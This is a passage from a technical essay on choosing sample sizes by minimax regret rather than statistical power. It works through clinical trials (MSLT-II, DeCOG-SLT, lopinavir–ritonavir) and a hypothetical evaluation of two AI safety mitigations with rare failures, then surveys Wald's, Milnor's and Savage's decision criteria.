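Exact calculation is harder when outcomes are scores, such as the severity of a harmful answer on a scale of 0 to 10. Manski and Tetenov instead use an inequality that Hoeffding published in 1963. If scores span a range M, the worse option comes out ahead in a sample of n per arm with a probability of at most exp(−nδ²/M²). Regret is then at most δ × exp(−nδ²/M²). This expression is largest at δ = M/√(2n), where it equals M/√(2en), with e = 2.718. Keeping it at or below ε requires

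n ≥ (1/2e) × (M/ε)² ≈ 0.184 × (M/ε)²

This guarantee holds for any distribution of scores within the range, but it requires large samples. For failure rates and an ε of one point, it gives 1,840 runs per arm, while the exact calculation gives 145. At the gap where the bound peaks, the inequality caps the probability of a wrong choice at 61%, but the actual probability is at most about 16%. For MSLT-II, where welfare ranges from −0.2 to 1, the bound would require about 3,700 patients per arm, nearly four times as many as the trial had. Planners should therefore use it only if they cannot calculate maximum regret more directly.

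The bound extends to K options, which an ordinary significance test does not do easily. For three options, the required number per arm is (K − 1)² = 4 times as large. From four options on, a different bound is lower:

n ≥ ln K × (M/ε)²

Since the logarithm grows slowly, going from four options to seven increases the required size of each arm by only about 40%. Manski and Tetenov apply a slightly tighter version of the bound to a trial of seven drug treatments for high blood pressure. The trial's investigators regarded a 15-point difference in success rates as clinically important. With ε set to 15 points, 81 patients per arm would be enough, and the trial had between 178 and 188. For a given total sample, both bounds are lowest when all arms are the same size.

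Sometimes the decision maker can choose a different treatment for each group of patients, or a different mitigation for each type of use. To keep the overall shortfall small, Manski and Tetenov recommend making each group's sample size proportional to the two-thirds power of its share of the total, so a group eight times as common as another gets four times the sample.

They also consider what happens if the sample represents only part of the population. Suppose a fraction κ of later uses comes from a kind the evaluation never samples, and the developer assumes nothing about how the options perform there. In the worst case, those uses add κM to regret, however many runs the developer makes. The sample must then achieve a tighter tolerance on the rest, (ε − κM)/(1 − κ). For failure rates with an ε of one percentage point, leaving half a percent of uses uncovered cuts the remaining tolerance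 to about half a point, which quadruples the sample. If more than 1% of uses are uncovered, no sample size can guarantee the tolerance under this approach. An AI developer has the same problem when the test prompts omit some of what users ask.

### What power at one difference leaves out

Manski and Tetenov show that a design's maximum regret is higher than the target difference times the accepted chance of missing it. The table compares their figures for a one-sided 5% test with the maximum regret the empirical success rule would have on the same data, calculated as 0.170s. All differences and regrets are in percentage points.

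| Target difference | Power | Sample per arm | Regret at the target | Maximum regret, 5% test | Maximum regret, empirical success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30,912 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 80% | 1,236 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 80% | 309 | 2.00 | 3.38 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 90% | 427 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0.58 |

In the third row, the test has a 20% chance of missing a 10-point improvement, for a regret of 2 points. A true improvement of about 6 points would matter less to each patient, but the test would miss it 57% of the time, which gives the maximum regret of 3.4 points. Raising the power to 90% halves regret at the target difference but reduces maximum regret by only about a seventh.

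For any design with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the target difference equals 2.487 standard errors. Maximum regret is 0.837 standard errors, or about a third of the target difference. A reader who knows the power but not the target difference therefore cannot tell how large the maximum regret is. The last column shows that a developer who already has 309 runs per arm could reduce maximum regret from 3.4 points to 0.7 by changing only the decision rule.

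### Reading ε off a power calculation

Sizing a trial this way requires choosing ε. Few evaluators have experience with that, but many have already chosen a target difference and a power. Manski and Tetenov used MSLT-II's target difference and power to set ε for that trial. The investigators had accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference in survival, so they had implicitly accepted a regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085.

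This is a reasonable starting point, but it only loosely matches the trial's design. The investigators chose 5 points as a difference in survival, whereas Manski and Tetenov apply the tolerance to welfare after subtracting the harm from lymphedema. Also, 0.0085 is the planned test's regret only at the target difference. If doctors had operated only when the trial showed a significant survival gain from dissection, the maximum regret in survival would have been about 0.0176, by the same approximation as before but with 1.960 in place of 1.645 for a two-sided test. That is about twice the limit that Manski and Tetenov derived from the same design.

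An evaluator could instead use that larger figure as ε, reasoning that it describes what the accepted design delivers. For MSLT-II, this would reduce the sample from 244 to about 57 patients per arm.

A third possibility is to set ε equal to the smallest difference that matters in practice, as Manski and Tetenov suggested in 2015 and Manski repeats in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026). The argument is that if two treatments differ by less than this amount, choosing the worse one does no meaningful harm. But ε limits the average loss at every true difference, including large ones, so an ε of 5 points permits a 25% chance of losing 20 points. For MSLT-II, an ε of 5 points would require only about 7 patients per arm, and few doctors would choose between two cancer treatments based on 14 patients. Multiplying the target difference by the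 accepted chance of missing it, as Manski and Tetenov did for MSLT-II, gives a much more defensible limit.

Any faults in a power calculation also carry over to an ε taken from it. Tetenov mentions a suspicion that researchers often pick the target difference afterwards, to justify a sample size they settled on for other reasons. An ε based on such a target would reflect the original budget more than anyone's view of a tolerable loss.

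The choice of ε largely determines how much smaller the sample becomes. Let β be the accepted chance of missing the target difference Δ, and let ε = βΔ. Then the power calculation requires (z_α + z_β)² × V/Δ² per arm, and the regret criterion requires (0.170/β)² × V/Δ². For a one-sided 5% test and the same V in both formulas, the comparison looks like this:

| Power | Sample for power, in multiples of V/Δ² | Sample for ε = βΔ, in multiples of V/Δ² | Ratio |
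|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.2 | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| 90% | 8.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 10.8 | 11.6 | 0.9 |

At 95% power, the regret criterion requires slightly more data than the power calculation, because halving β halves ε, which quadruples the regret sample size. Switching to regret therefore does not guarantee a smaller evaluation.

The 24-fold gap and the saving in MSLT-II therefore measure different things. The 24-fold gap compares two decision rules, a 5% test and the empirical success rule, that have to meet the same ε. The MSLT-II figures compare two design criteria. Designing for a stated power required 1,939 patients, while designing for a stated maximum regret under the empirical success rule required 488, a fourfold saving. The two calculations also used different values of V. The investigators' power calculation, treated as a comparison of two proportions, implies a V of about 0.28,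 roughly what survival rates of 80% and 85% would produce. Manski and Tetenov made a more cautious assumption about the true rates and used 0.61. If both calculations had used the same V, the saving would have been about 8.5-fold.

### A real trial of almost the recommended size

While MSLT-II was under way, German hospitals ran DeCOG-SLT, a trial of the same two treatments with 483 patients, five fewer than Manski and Tetenov's total. *Selective Sentinel Node Dissection in Melanoma with Trends and Future Directions* summarizes the trial's final results. For the main outcome, survival without distant metastases, the hazard ratio for dissection against observation was 1.08. The estimated risk was therefore 8% higher with dissection, but the 90% interval ran from 17% lower to 39% higher. The review notes the trial's limited statistical power, and Faries and colleagues write that its size and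 follow-up at the time did not allow definitive conclusions.

Someone who only had to choose between the treatments could still have used the smaller trial's result. Its estimate slightly favored observation, which also spares patients an operation and its side effects, and the result of the much larger MSLT-II was in the same direction. This one agreement is weak evidence for relying on small trials in general, since by design they will sometimes favor the wrong treatment.

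Suppose MSLT-II's estimates of survival and of lymphedema after dissection are the true rates, so that observation is better by 4.8 points on Manski and Tetenov's scale. A trial with 244 patients per arm would then wrongly favor dissection about 7% of the time, giving a regret of about 0.3 points, well under the tolerance of 0.85. With the number of patients that MSLT-II enrolled, the chance would be about 0.1% and the regret would be almost zero.

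Enrolling the other 1,451 patients would therefore have gained each future patient about 0.3 points of welfare, equivalent to three more three-year survivors per thousand. That gain is too small to justify such a large trial if the result guides treatment for a few hundred people, but it could easily be enough if the result guides treatment for tens of thousands. The tolerance of 0.0085 is the same in either case, because neither the power calculation nor the ε derived from it depends on how many people the decision will affect.

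## A worked design for two mitigations with rare failures

In MSLT-II, about one patient in seven died within three years. A good safety mitigation fails far less often, which can make the required sample much smaller or much larger, depending on what the developer assumes and tolerates. The example below is hypothetical, and its figures come from the formulas above, recomputed with exact binomial or Poisson probabilities where expected counts are small.

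A developer has two new mitigations, A and B, and believes that neither fails in more than 1% of runs. If one fails in 1% of runs and the other in 0.5%, the developer will accept a 20% chance of choosing the worse one. Multiplying that chance by the half-point difference, as Manski and Tetenov did for MSLT-II, gives a tolerable shortfall of ε = 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. The developer will follow the empirical success rule and toss a coin on a tie. For comparison, a two-sided 5% test needs 4,670 runs per arm to detect the half-point difference with 80% power.

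### Planning without a rate cap

The regret formula is n = V × (0.170/ε)², where V is the largest variance the developer considers possible. A developer who rules out no failure rates has to use V = 0.5, which occurs when both mitigations fail about half the time. This gives 0.5 × 170² = 14,450 runs per arm, three times the sample size from the power calculation. Hoeffding's inequality gives about 184,000.

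The sample size of 14,450 is so large because it guards against a case in which B fails in 50.2% of runs, A fails in 49.8%, and the developer picks B 23% of the time. A developer who believes that both mitigations fail in under 1% of runs doesn't need to plan for this case. The power calculation left it out by starting from a failure rate of 1%. With a starting rate of 50%, detecting a difference of half a percentage point would have taken about 157,000 runs per arm. Anyone who calculates power has to enter a baseline rate, and so uses the knowledge that failures are rare, perhaps without noticing. A developer who limits regret has to add that knowledge explicitly, as an upper limit on both failure rates.

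### A rate cap of 1%

Call the rate cap p. When failures are rare, V is close to the sum of the two failure rates, so it cannot exceed 2p. The formula becomes

n ≈ 2p × (0.170/ε)² ≈ 0.058 × p/ε²

With p = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, this comes to about 570 runs per arm after multiplying by the factor 1 − p, which the approximation omits.

570 is still slightly too many, because the calculation behind it assumes that both failure rates are 1%, in which case A and B are equally good and no choice can be wrong. If the rates differ by δ and neither exceeds the cap, V is at most about 2p − δ. With that correction, the normal approximation gives 450 runs. An exact search over a fine grid of rates, like Manski's but limited to rates from 0 to 1%, gives about 460.

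The table gives some of the results for 460 runs per arm.

| True failure rates, B and A | Chance of choosing B | Regret, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.9% | 44% | 0.044 |
| 1% and 0.8% | 38% | 0.075 |
| 1% and 0.6% | 25% | 0.100 |
| 1% and 0.4% | 14% | 0.083 |
| 1% and 0.2% | 5% | 0.041 |
| 1% and 0% | 0.5% | 0.005 |

In the worst case, the developer can expect 4.6 failures from B and fewer than three from A. These counts are too small for any significance test to have much power, but they are enough here because the developer only wants to avoid losing more than a tenth of a point on average.

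No other decision rule would need fewer runs. Suppose the developer knew that one mitigation fails in 1% of runs and the other in 0.6%, but not which is which. The one with fewer observed failures would always be more likely to be better, and a tie would favor neither. No rule can therefore do better than the empirical success rule at these failure rates, which are where its regret is largest.

This argument requires the same cap for both mitigations. In *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, Guggenberger and Huang (2025) tried an asymmetric restriction, requiring the second treatment's success rate to lie between 0.9 and 1.2 times the first's. With five observations per arm, an empirical success rule that gave ties to the second treatment had a maximum regret of 5.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the best rule their algorithm found. With 50 per arm,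 the figures were 1.9 and 1.7. A developer who has good reason to think one mitigation can be only slightly worse but might be much better should therefore compute a rule for that situation.

The saving depends almost entirely on the cap. With ε fixed at 0.001, the required sample is as follows.

| Cap on both failure rates | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| None | 14,450 |
| 10% | 5,100 |
| 2% | 1,000 |
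| 1% | 460 |
| 0.5% | 210 |
| 0.2% or lower | 0 |

The last row follows because choosing a mitigation by coin toss has an expected regret of half the gap between the two rates. If neither rate exceeds 0.2%, that regret is at most 0.1 percentage points, which the developer has already agreed to tolerate. At a cap of 10%, limiting regret takes more runs than the original power calculation called for.

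### Supporting the cap with a pilot

A developer can test a proposed cap with a pilot, a preliminary batch of runs. For a 95% upper bound of 1%, the pilot needs about 300 runs without a failure (exactly 299 by Kaur's calculation). Reaching the same bound takes about 474 runs if one fails and about 1,050 if five fail.

A mitigation with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the cap, would usually miss this standard, because it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure. To have an 80% chance of confirming the 1% cap for such a mitigation, the pilot would need about 1,900 runs, four times as many as the evaluation it is meant to shorten. So it makes little sense to run a pilot just to establish a tight cap. The developer would do better to take the cap from existing data, such as earlier evaluations of the same mitigation, or to settle for a looser one.

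Suppose a pilot of 300 runs per arm produces one failure for A and two for B. The upper bounds on their failure rates are 1.6% and 2.1%. Assuming that neither rate exceeds 2.1% leads to about 1,070 further runs per arm, or 1,370 including the pilot, which is less than a third of the 4,670 required by the power calculation. If the developer also counts the pilot's failures in the final comparison, the guarantee is no longer exact, because the same failures influence both the sample size and the choice of mitigation.

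Using the upper bound instead of the pilot's own estimate is important because, after a pilot without failures, the estimated V is zero and the regret formula gives n = 0. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) describes the same danger in a related problem, dividing a fixed number of observations between two arms. The textbook solution gives more observations to the arm with the more variable outcomes, and estimates the variability from the pilot. If all the pilot outcomes in one arm are identical, its estimated variance is zero and the formula assigns it no observations.

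Yamin's remedy is to consider every pair of variances that the pilot has not ruled out, and to choose the division of runs between the arms that minimizes the worst-case loss of precision. This limit on the loss holds with a probability the experimenter sets in advance, such as 95%. A cap taken from an upper confidence bound applies the same principle to the number of runs. The division matters little here, because with failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, arms of equal size give a variance only 3% above that of the best possible division.

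A pilot can be wrong by chance or because its prompts are unrepresentative. Chance errors do little harm, because they happen mainly when the true rate is just above the cap. A mitigation that fails in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing the 299-run pilot, but one that fails in 2% has only a 0.24% chance.

Unrepresentative prompts are a more serious problem. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the few queries most likely to produce the harmful behavior. If every pilot run uses a new prompt drawn at random from real use, the upper bound is valid however unevenly failures are spread across prompts. But if the developer writes 300 prompts from a dozen templates, the pilot may contain none of the dangerous queries, and no confidence bound will show that they are missing.

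### If the cap is wrong

Suppose the developer assumes a 1% cap on failure rates and makes 460 runs per arm, but the true rates can be higher. Maximum regret then grows roughly with the square root of the true limit. It is about 0.14 percentage points if rates can reach 2%, 0.23 if they can reach 5%, and 0.56 if they can take any value. Setting the cap too low by a factor of five therefore only slightly more than doubles maximum regret, though that may still be unacceptable.

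The evaluation can also show that the cap is too low. If a mitigation fails in at most 1% of runs, the chance of nine or more failures in 460 runs is under 5%. A developer who sees that many should adopt a higher cap and extend the evaluation to the sample size that cap requires.

The cap matters because sample sizes based on maximum regret can be very sensitive to what the planner rules out. Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, show this for a different problem, in which the people in the experiment belong to the population that the decision will affect. With a population of 500, the best experiment by this criterion has 100 participants if the planner assumes that the treatments differ by at most one unit, but only 24 if they might differ by up to ten. If the planner assumes a limit on the difference but not on the noise in the outcomes, worst-case regret is the same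 for every sample size, so the criterion gives no guidance. The developer's problem still has an answer without a cap, 14,450, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome has a natural limit.

### One failure in ten thousand

Now suppose the mitigations fail a hundred times less often, so that each has a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 runs. The required sample size depends on whether the developer also makes ε a hundred times smaller.

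If the developer still cares about halving the failure rate and accepts a 20% chance of missing it, ε shrinks in proportion, to 0.2 × 0.00005 = 0.00001. The rare-failure formula gives about 58,000 runs per arm, and the exact calculation gives 46,000. The power calculation requires 471,000. Both methods need a hundred times as many runs as before, so the ratio between them is unchanged.

If ε stays at 0.001, the developer needs no evaluation, because the gap between the two mitigations cannot exceed 0.0001. Even if the developer were certain to choose the worse one, the loss would be at most a tenth of what they tolerate.

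| Rate cap | Runs per arm for 80% power to detect a halving | Runs per arm, ε at a tenth of the cap | Runs per arm, ε fixed at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,670 | 460 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 47,050 | 4,600 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 470,900 | 46,000 | 0 |

The formula n = 0.058 × p/ε² explains the two patterns. If ε is fixed, n falls as failures become rarer. If ε is a constant multiple of p, ε = rp, then n = 0.058/(r²p), which rises in proportion to 1/p. The number of failures to collect from each arm then stays the same, as it does in the power calculation, and is at most 4.6 here.

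Limiting regret therefore doesn't solve the problem of rare failures. With a proportional ε, it cuts the sample by a factor of ten in this example, but the sample still grows as failures become rarer. With an absolute ε, that growth disappears because the developer has decided that small differences between rare failure rates don't matter. Whether they do depends on how many people will use the system and how much harm one failure does.

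### From ε to extra failures

Multiplying ε by the expected number of uses gives the number of extra failures it allows. Over a billion uses, an ε of 0.001 allows a million extra failures, and even a stricter ε of 0.00001 allows 10,000. A popular system can reach a billion uses quickly. Jones and colleagues contrast evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day.

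The 10,000 extra failures is an average for the worst pair of failure rates, so the actual number may differ and can be higher. For that pair, B fails in 0.01% of uses and A in 0.006%. The developer has about a 75% chance of choosing A, which causes no extra failures, and a 25% chance of choosing B, which causes 40,000. The average alone is therefore not enough to guide a developer who could tolerate 10,000 extra failures but not 40,000.

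The conversion also assumes that failures are as common in use as in the evaluation, which is rarely true of red-team prompts. If one real request in 1,000 resembles the test prompts, and the others never cause a failure, an ε of 0.001 on the test set corresponds to 1,000 extra failures per billion uses.

If the developer sets ε by fixing the total number of extra failures it will accept, a large enough deployment will require an evaluation nobody could run. For example, accepting 100 extra failures over a billion uses makes ε one in ten million. With a cap of one failure in 10,000 runs, the formula then requires about 580 million runs per arm. The developer therefore has to weigh the failures against the cost of further runs, as in the product experiments discussed later.

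### When neither mitigation fails

The evaluation with 460 runs per arm will often end without any failures if the mitigations are better than the cap suggests. With true failure rates of 0.1% for B and 0.05% for A, this happens half the time, and the developer then chooses by coin toss. Across all possible results, the developer picks the worse mitigation in 41% of evaluations, hardly better than chance. But the two rates differ by only 0.05 percentage points, so regret is 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of the tolerance.

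Regret from such ties is easiest to calculate when A never fails. The developer can then choose B only if B also has no failures, which has probability (1 − p_B)^n, and the coin lands the wrong way. Regret is

½ × p_B × (1 − p_B)^n ≈ ½ × p_B × e^(−n × p_B)

This is largest when p_B = 1/n, where it equals about 0.184/n. For 460 runs it is 0.04 points.

When failures are this rare, a result with no failures is only weak evidence about how safe each mitigation is. Kaur calculates that 520 runs without a failure are 0.77 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%. Someone who started with even odds on the two rates would still give the higher one a 43% chance.

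A single failure in one arm helps the developer choose. If one mitigation's failure rate is twice the other's, a result of one failure to none doubles the odds that the mitigation that failed is the worse one. Each additional failure in the difference doubles the odds again. The empirical success rule picks the mitigation with fewer failures even when the difference is one failure, and that choice is right more often than not.

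Developers may prefer to keep the mitigation already in use after a tie, but this increases regret when failures are rare. If A never fails and B is the incumbent, keeping B on every tie doubles the regret from ties without failures, to 0.368/n. Over all pairs of rates below the 1% cap, it raises maximum regret from 0.10 to about 0.125 points, and the developer would need nearly 700 runs per arm to bring it back to 0.10.

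Guggenberger and Huang report a similar effect for unrestricted rates. With five observations per arm, a rule that gives all ties above a 50% success rate to the same treatment has a maximum regret 30% higher than the best rule, which splits ties evenly. With 100 per arm, it is 8% higher. An evaluation of 460 runs with a handful of failures behaves like the sample with five per arm because it produces ties about as often.

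Splitting later uses evenly between A and B has the same expected regret as choosing one by coin toss, but the split always loses half the gap, while the coin toss has an even chance of losing all of it or none. If a developer can deploy both mitigations side by side, splitting also lets them keep comparing the two in real use.

### Failures of unequal severity

So far every failure has counted the same, but one may be a mildly rude answer and another may be working instructions for a weapon. The developer can give each failure a severity weight and compare the average harm per run. The required sample then depends mainly on the most severe failures, because the variance depends on the square of each weight.

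Suppose minor failures have a weight of 1 and a cap of 1%, as before, and the developer adds grave failures with a weight of 100 and a cap of 0.01%. At the caps, each kind contributes 0.01 to the average harm per run, or half the total. But in each arm, minor failures contribute 0.01 × 1² = 0.01 to the variance, while grave failures contribute 0.0001 × 100² = 1. Grave failures therefore account for about 99% of the variance, although they are only about 1% of all failures.

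Since average harm has doubled, the developer also doubles ε, to 0.002. With V = 2.02, the formula gives about 14,600 runs per arm, 25 times as many as for minor failures alone. Even then, the developer can expect at most 1.5 grave failures in each arm, too few for the normal approximation to be more than a rough guide. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation but requires about 460 million runs, because it allows for outcomes anywhere between 0 and 100.

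A method called coarsening gives a more useful guarantee. The developer divides all weights by the largest, so that a grave failure scores 1 and a minor one 0.01. Each run is then randomly counted as a failure with probability equal to its score, so a grave failure always counts and a minor one has a one in a hundred chance of counting. The developer applies the empirical success rule to the resulting counts. Guggenberger and Huang prove that a rule with the lowest possible maximum regret for yes-or-no outcomes keeps that property when applied to graded outcomes in this way, even if planners have restricted the possible averages.

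In the example, rescaling makes the cap on average harm 0.0002 and ε 0.00002. Since ε is again a tenth of the cap, the exact calculation gives about 23,000 runs per arm. This is more than 14,600, but it requires no normal approximation and no separate cap on grave failures. It holds for any mixture of severities whose average harm stays below the cap, including the worst case, in which every failure is grave. However, the rule ignores 99 of every 100 minor failures. A developer who wants to use them all can compare the ordinary averages instead, but must then calculate maximum regret by simulation, which requires a believable cap on grave failures.

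## The lopinavir–ritonavir trial: justifying a decision criterion

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a trial in China randomly assigned 99 adults hospitalized with severe disease to standard care plus lopinavir–ritonavir, a pair of antiviral drugs, and 100 to standard care alone. Within 28 days, 19 patients in the drug group (19.2%) and 25 in the standard-care group (25.0%) died. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in death rates ran from 17.3 percentage points lower with the drugs to 5.7 points higher. Because this interval and others like it included zero, Cao and colleagues, who ran the trial, concluded they had observed no benefit beyond standard care. The US National Institutes of Health's treatment guidelines later described the findings as negative.

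Manski, who recounts the case, objects that zero has no special status among the values in an interval. The trial's interval is centered on a reduction of 5.8 points, so a reduction of 11.6 points fits the data as well as no reduction does. The median time to improvement was also a day shorter for patients on the drugs. Manski thinks a clinician could reasonably have taken these results as suggestive evidence that the drugs helped.

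### Three ways to read 19 deaths against 25

Suppose a doctor must choose between the two treatments in this trial based only on mortality. The observed difference in mortality is 0.99 standard errors. A two-sided 5% test requires 1.96, so a doctor who follows it keeps standard care, while one who follows the empirical success rule adopts lopinavir–ritonavir because fewer patients died on it.

A Bayesian doctor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible true rates, and updates it with the data. If every mortality rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the drugs reduce mortality is about 84% after the trial. The doctor then expects 0.5 more deaths per 100 patients from adopting the drugs than from using whichever treatment is truly better, and 6.2 more from keeping standard care. The 84% comes from the same evidence that failed the significance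 test. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2023) points out that when the estimate follows a bell curve and the prior is flat, the probability of benefit is one minus the one-sided p-value, which is 16% here.

Flat priors favor the drugs because they treat enormous effects as just as likely as small ones. A doctor who expects no effect on mortality, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, ends up with a 63% probability of benefit and still adopts the drugs. A doctor who expects the drugs to raise mortality by 1 point, with the same standard deviation, still expects slight harm after the trial and keeps standard care.

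The doctor can also compare the two rules by their maximum regret. With about 100 patients per arm and no limit on the true rates, the maximum regret is 1.2 deaths per 100 patients for the empirical success rule and 7.3 for the two-sided test.

### What larger trials found

Later trials found that the drugs did not reduce deaths. In the British RECOVERY trial, 23% of 1,616 patients on lopinavir–ritonavir died within 28 days, compared with 22% of 3,424 on usual care. In Solidarity, a World Health Organization trial, 148 of 1,399 patients given the drugs died, compared with 146 of 1,372 in the comparison group. A doctor who waited for significance in 2020 therefore made a better choice than one who prescribed the drugs because fewer patients had died on them in the earlier trial.

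This doesn't show that the significance test is the better rule, because in a trial of this size it recommends standard care nearly every time, whether or not the drug works. RECOVERY also tested dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, which reduced mortality from 25.7% to 22.9%. The table gives each rule's regret, in deaths per 100 patients, for a trial with arms of 99 and 100 patients.

| True mortality, standard care and new treatment | Empirical success rule | Two-sided 5% test |
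|---|---|---|
| 22% and 23% (lopinavir–ritonavir in RECOVERY) | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 25.7% and 22.9% (dexamethasone in RECOVERY) | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 25% and 19.2% (the estimates from the Chinese trial) | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Worst case over all rates | 1.2 | 7.3 |

For a drug like dexamethasone, the test would have kept standard care in 93% of such trials, while the empirical success rule would have kept it in 32%. If most new treatments are useless or harmful, that favors the test. The next section covers regulators' further reasons for putting the burden of proof on a new drug. Manski replies that, in this case, standard care was itself new and changing quickly in early 2020, and had no record of good results to defer to.

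### Wald's framework

Neither rule wins in every row of the table, so choosing between them requires a principle for weighing the rows against each other. Abraham Wald, a statistician, set out the general problem in the 1940s. The decision maker lists the possible actions, the possible states (here, pairs of true mortality rates) and the loss from each action in each state. A decision rule assigns an action to every possible set of data. Wald judged a rule by its risk, the average loss over repeated samples from a given state:

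risk(state, rule) = average of loss(state, action the rule picks from the data)

Each rule therefore has one risk for each state. Wald next discarded every inadmissible rule. A rule is inadmissible if some other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. For example, a doctor who applies the empirical success rule to only the first half of the patients in each arm is using an inadmissible rule, because applying it to all of them is never worse and usually better.

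This step removes wasteful rules but leaves many others. For example, always keeping standard care regardless of the data is admissible, because any rule that sometimes adopts the drugs does worse when standard care is better. The decision maker needs another criterion to choose among the remaining rules.

Significance tests also have a basis in decision theory. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, show that a 5% test with 80% power keeps the largest risk at or below 5% for certain losses. These are 1 for wrongly adopting the new treatment, ¼ for missing an improvement at least as large as the target difference, and 0 for missing a smaller one. With these losses, however, missing an improvement of 6 points is as bad as missing one of 20, which a doctor counting deaths would not accept.

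### Averages, worst cases and regret

Three criteria dominate the literature. The Bayesian criterion averages each rule's risk over the states, weighted by a prior, and picks the rule with the lowest average. Minimax loss picks the rule whose risk in its worst state is lowest. (Authors who measure welfare instead of loss call it maximin.) Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, subtracts the loss of the best action in each state from the rule's risk in that state, then picks the rule whose largest difference is smallest.

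Subtracting the loss of the best action doesn't change which rule a Bayesian prefers. That loss depends on the state but not on the rule, so subtracting it lowers every rule's average loss by the same amount. It can change which rule is preferred by someone who plans for the worst case.

Suppose doctors know that 25% of patients die under standard care and want to decide whether to adopt a drug whose mortality is unknown. If they always keep standard care, mortality is 25% whatever the drug's true mortality. Any rule that adopts the drug after some possible trial result has a worse worst case, even if that result is 1,000 patients without a death. If the drug's true mortality is 30%, such a result is extremely unlikely but still possible, so average mortality under the rule is slightly above 25%. Under minimax loss, the doctors should therefore keep standard care whatever the trial shows,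 so they might as well not run it.

If both failure rates are unknown, minimax loss fails in another way, by giving a developer no reason to test either mitigation. If both rates are capped at 1%, the worst state is the one in which both mitigations fail in 1% of runs. Every rule has the same risk in that state, including one that always picks A and one that picks whichever mitigation failed more often.

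Minimax regret avoids both problems because it counts only losses that a different choice could have prevented. Suppose 25% of patients are known to die under standard care. Never adopting the drug then has a maximum regret of 25 percentage points, which occurs if the drug would have saved everyone. Adopting it when fewer than 25 of 100 trial patients die has a maximum regret of under one percentage point. When two mitigations fail equally often, regret is zero, so that case does not affect the choice.

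### What each criterion gives up

The mathematician John Milnor compared such criteria in *Games against Nature* (1954) by asking which changes to a decision problem should leave the choice unaffected. Three of his conditions separate the criteria discussed here:

- Adding the same amount to every option's loss in one state should not change the ranking of the options.
- Adding a new option should not change the ranking of the old ones.
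- Splitting a state into two identical copies should not change the ranking.

A single pair of options can show how each criterion violates one of them. Option A has a loss of 0 in state 1 and 6 in state 2, written (0, 6), and option B has losses of (5, 2). The table also includes weighting all states equally, the simplest way to average without a considered prior.

| Problem | Minimax loss | Minimax regret | Equal weights |
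|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0, 6), B = (5, 2) | B | A | A |
| 4 added to both losses in state 1 | A | A | A |
| Option C = (10, 0) added | B | B | A |
| State 2 split into two copies | B | A | B |

Milnor proved that each criterion is the only one to satisfy a particular list of conditions. Equal weighting follows from the first two conditions above together with some weaker ones, such as treating all states alike. Minimax loss satisfies all of these except the first. Minimax regret satisfies only a weaker form of the second, in which adding an option has no effect if it doesn't beat the best existing option in any state.

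Stoye (2011) derived the main decision criteria from a common set of axioms for Wald's setting, in which each state fixes the probabilities of the data but the states themselves have no probabilities. The independence axiom separates the two worst-case criteria, minimax regret and minimax loss. It says that mixing every option with the same lottery should not change their order, and it plays nearly the same role as Milnor's first condition. Minimax regret satisfies independence and minimax loss does not, but minimax regret has to let the ranking depend on which options are available.

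A Bayesian with a real prior can satisfy all three of Milnor's conditions, because splitting a state divides its probability between the copies. Savage himself proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if they had a prior and minimized expected loss. But his proof does not determine which prior to use. Armstrong and colleagues also review a long history of objections to the axioms, beginning with Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 argument that a reasonable person may break them when probabilities are unknown. Manski (2018), in *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, concludes that no criterion is uniquely optimal, but he favors minimax regret because it measures how close a choice comes to the best one in every state.

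Axioms do not settle the matter, then, and a planner has to ask how much each criterion's weakness matters for the decision at hand.

### Options that change the choice without being chosen

The third row of the table above is an example of menu dependence, which the statistician Herman Chernoff raised as an objection in the 1950s. With only A and B available, the lowest losses in the two states are 0 and 2. The regrets are then (0, 4) for A and (5, 0) for B, so A has the lower maximum. Adding C reduces the lowest loss in state 2 to 0. The regrets become (0, 6) for A, (5, 2) for B and (10, 0) for C, so B now has the lowest maximum. Someone who prefers B could therefore get it adopted by proposing C, even though nobody chooses C.

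One defense is that C is relevant because it shows that the whole loss in state 2 was avoidable, which makes A's loss of 6 there harder to excuse. This may persuade a decision maker who expects others to compare the outcome with the best one available, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the choice between A and B should depend only on their losses.

A better defense is that the problem hardly arises when sizing an evaluation of two mitigations. Kitagawa and colleagues note that statisticians measure regret against the ideal choice given full knowledge of the state. Considering more ways to analyze the data therefore does not change anyone's regret, and only adding a third mitigation, C, could. Even then, a developer using the empirical success rule would rank A and B by their own failure counts, regardless of C's results. The sample size would change, because there would be more ways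 to choose wrongly.

This defense relies on the empirical success rule, not on the minimax-regret criterion itself. Manski and Tetenov noted in 2015 that exact minimax-regret rules were known only for two treatments with equal or nearly equal samples. For more treatments, they calculated sample sizes large enough to limit the regret of the empirical success rule, without claiming that no other rule could do better. If adopting neither mitigation or using both together is a realistic option, a developer should include it in the comparison from the start.

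### Deciding which states are possible

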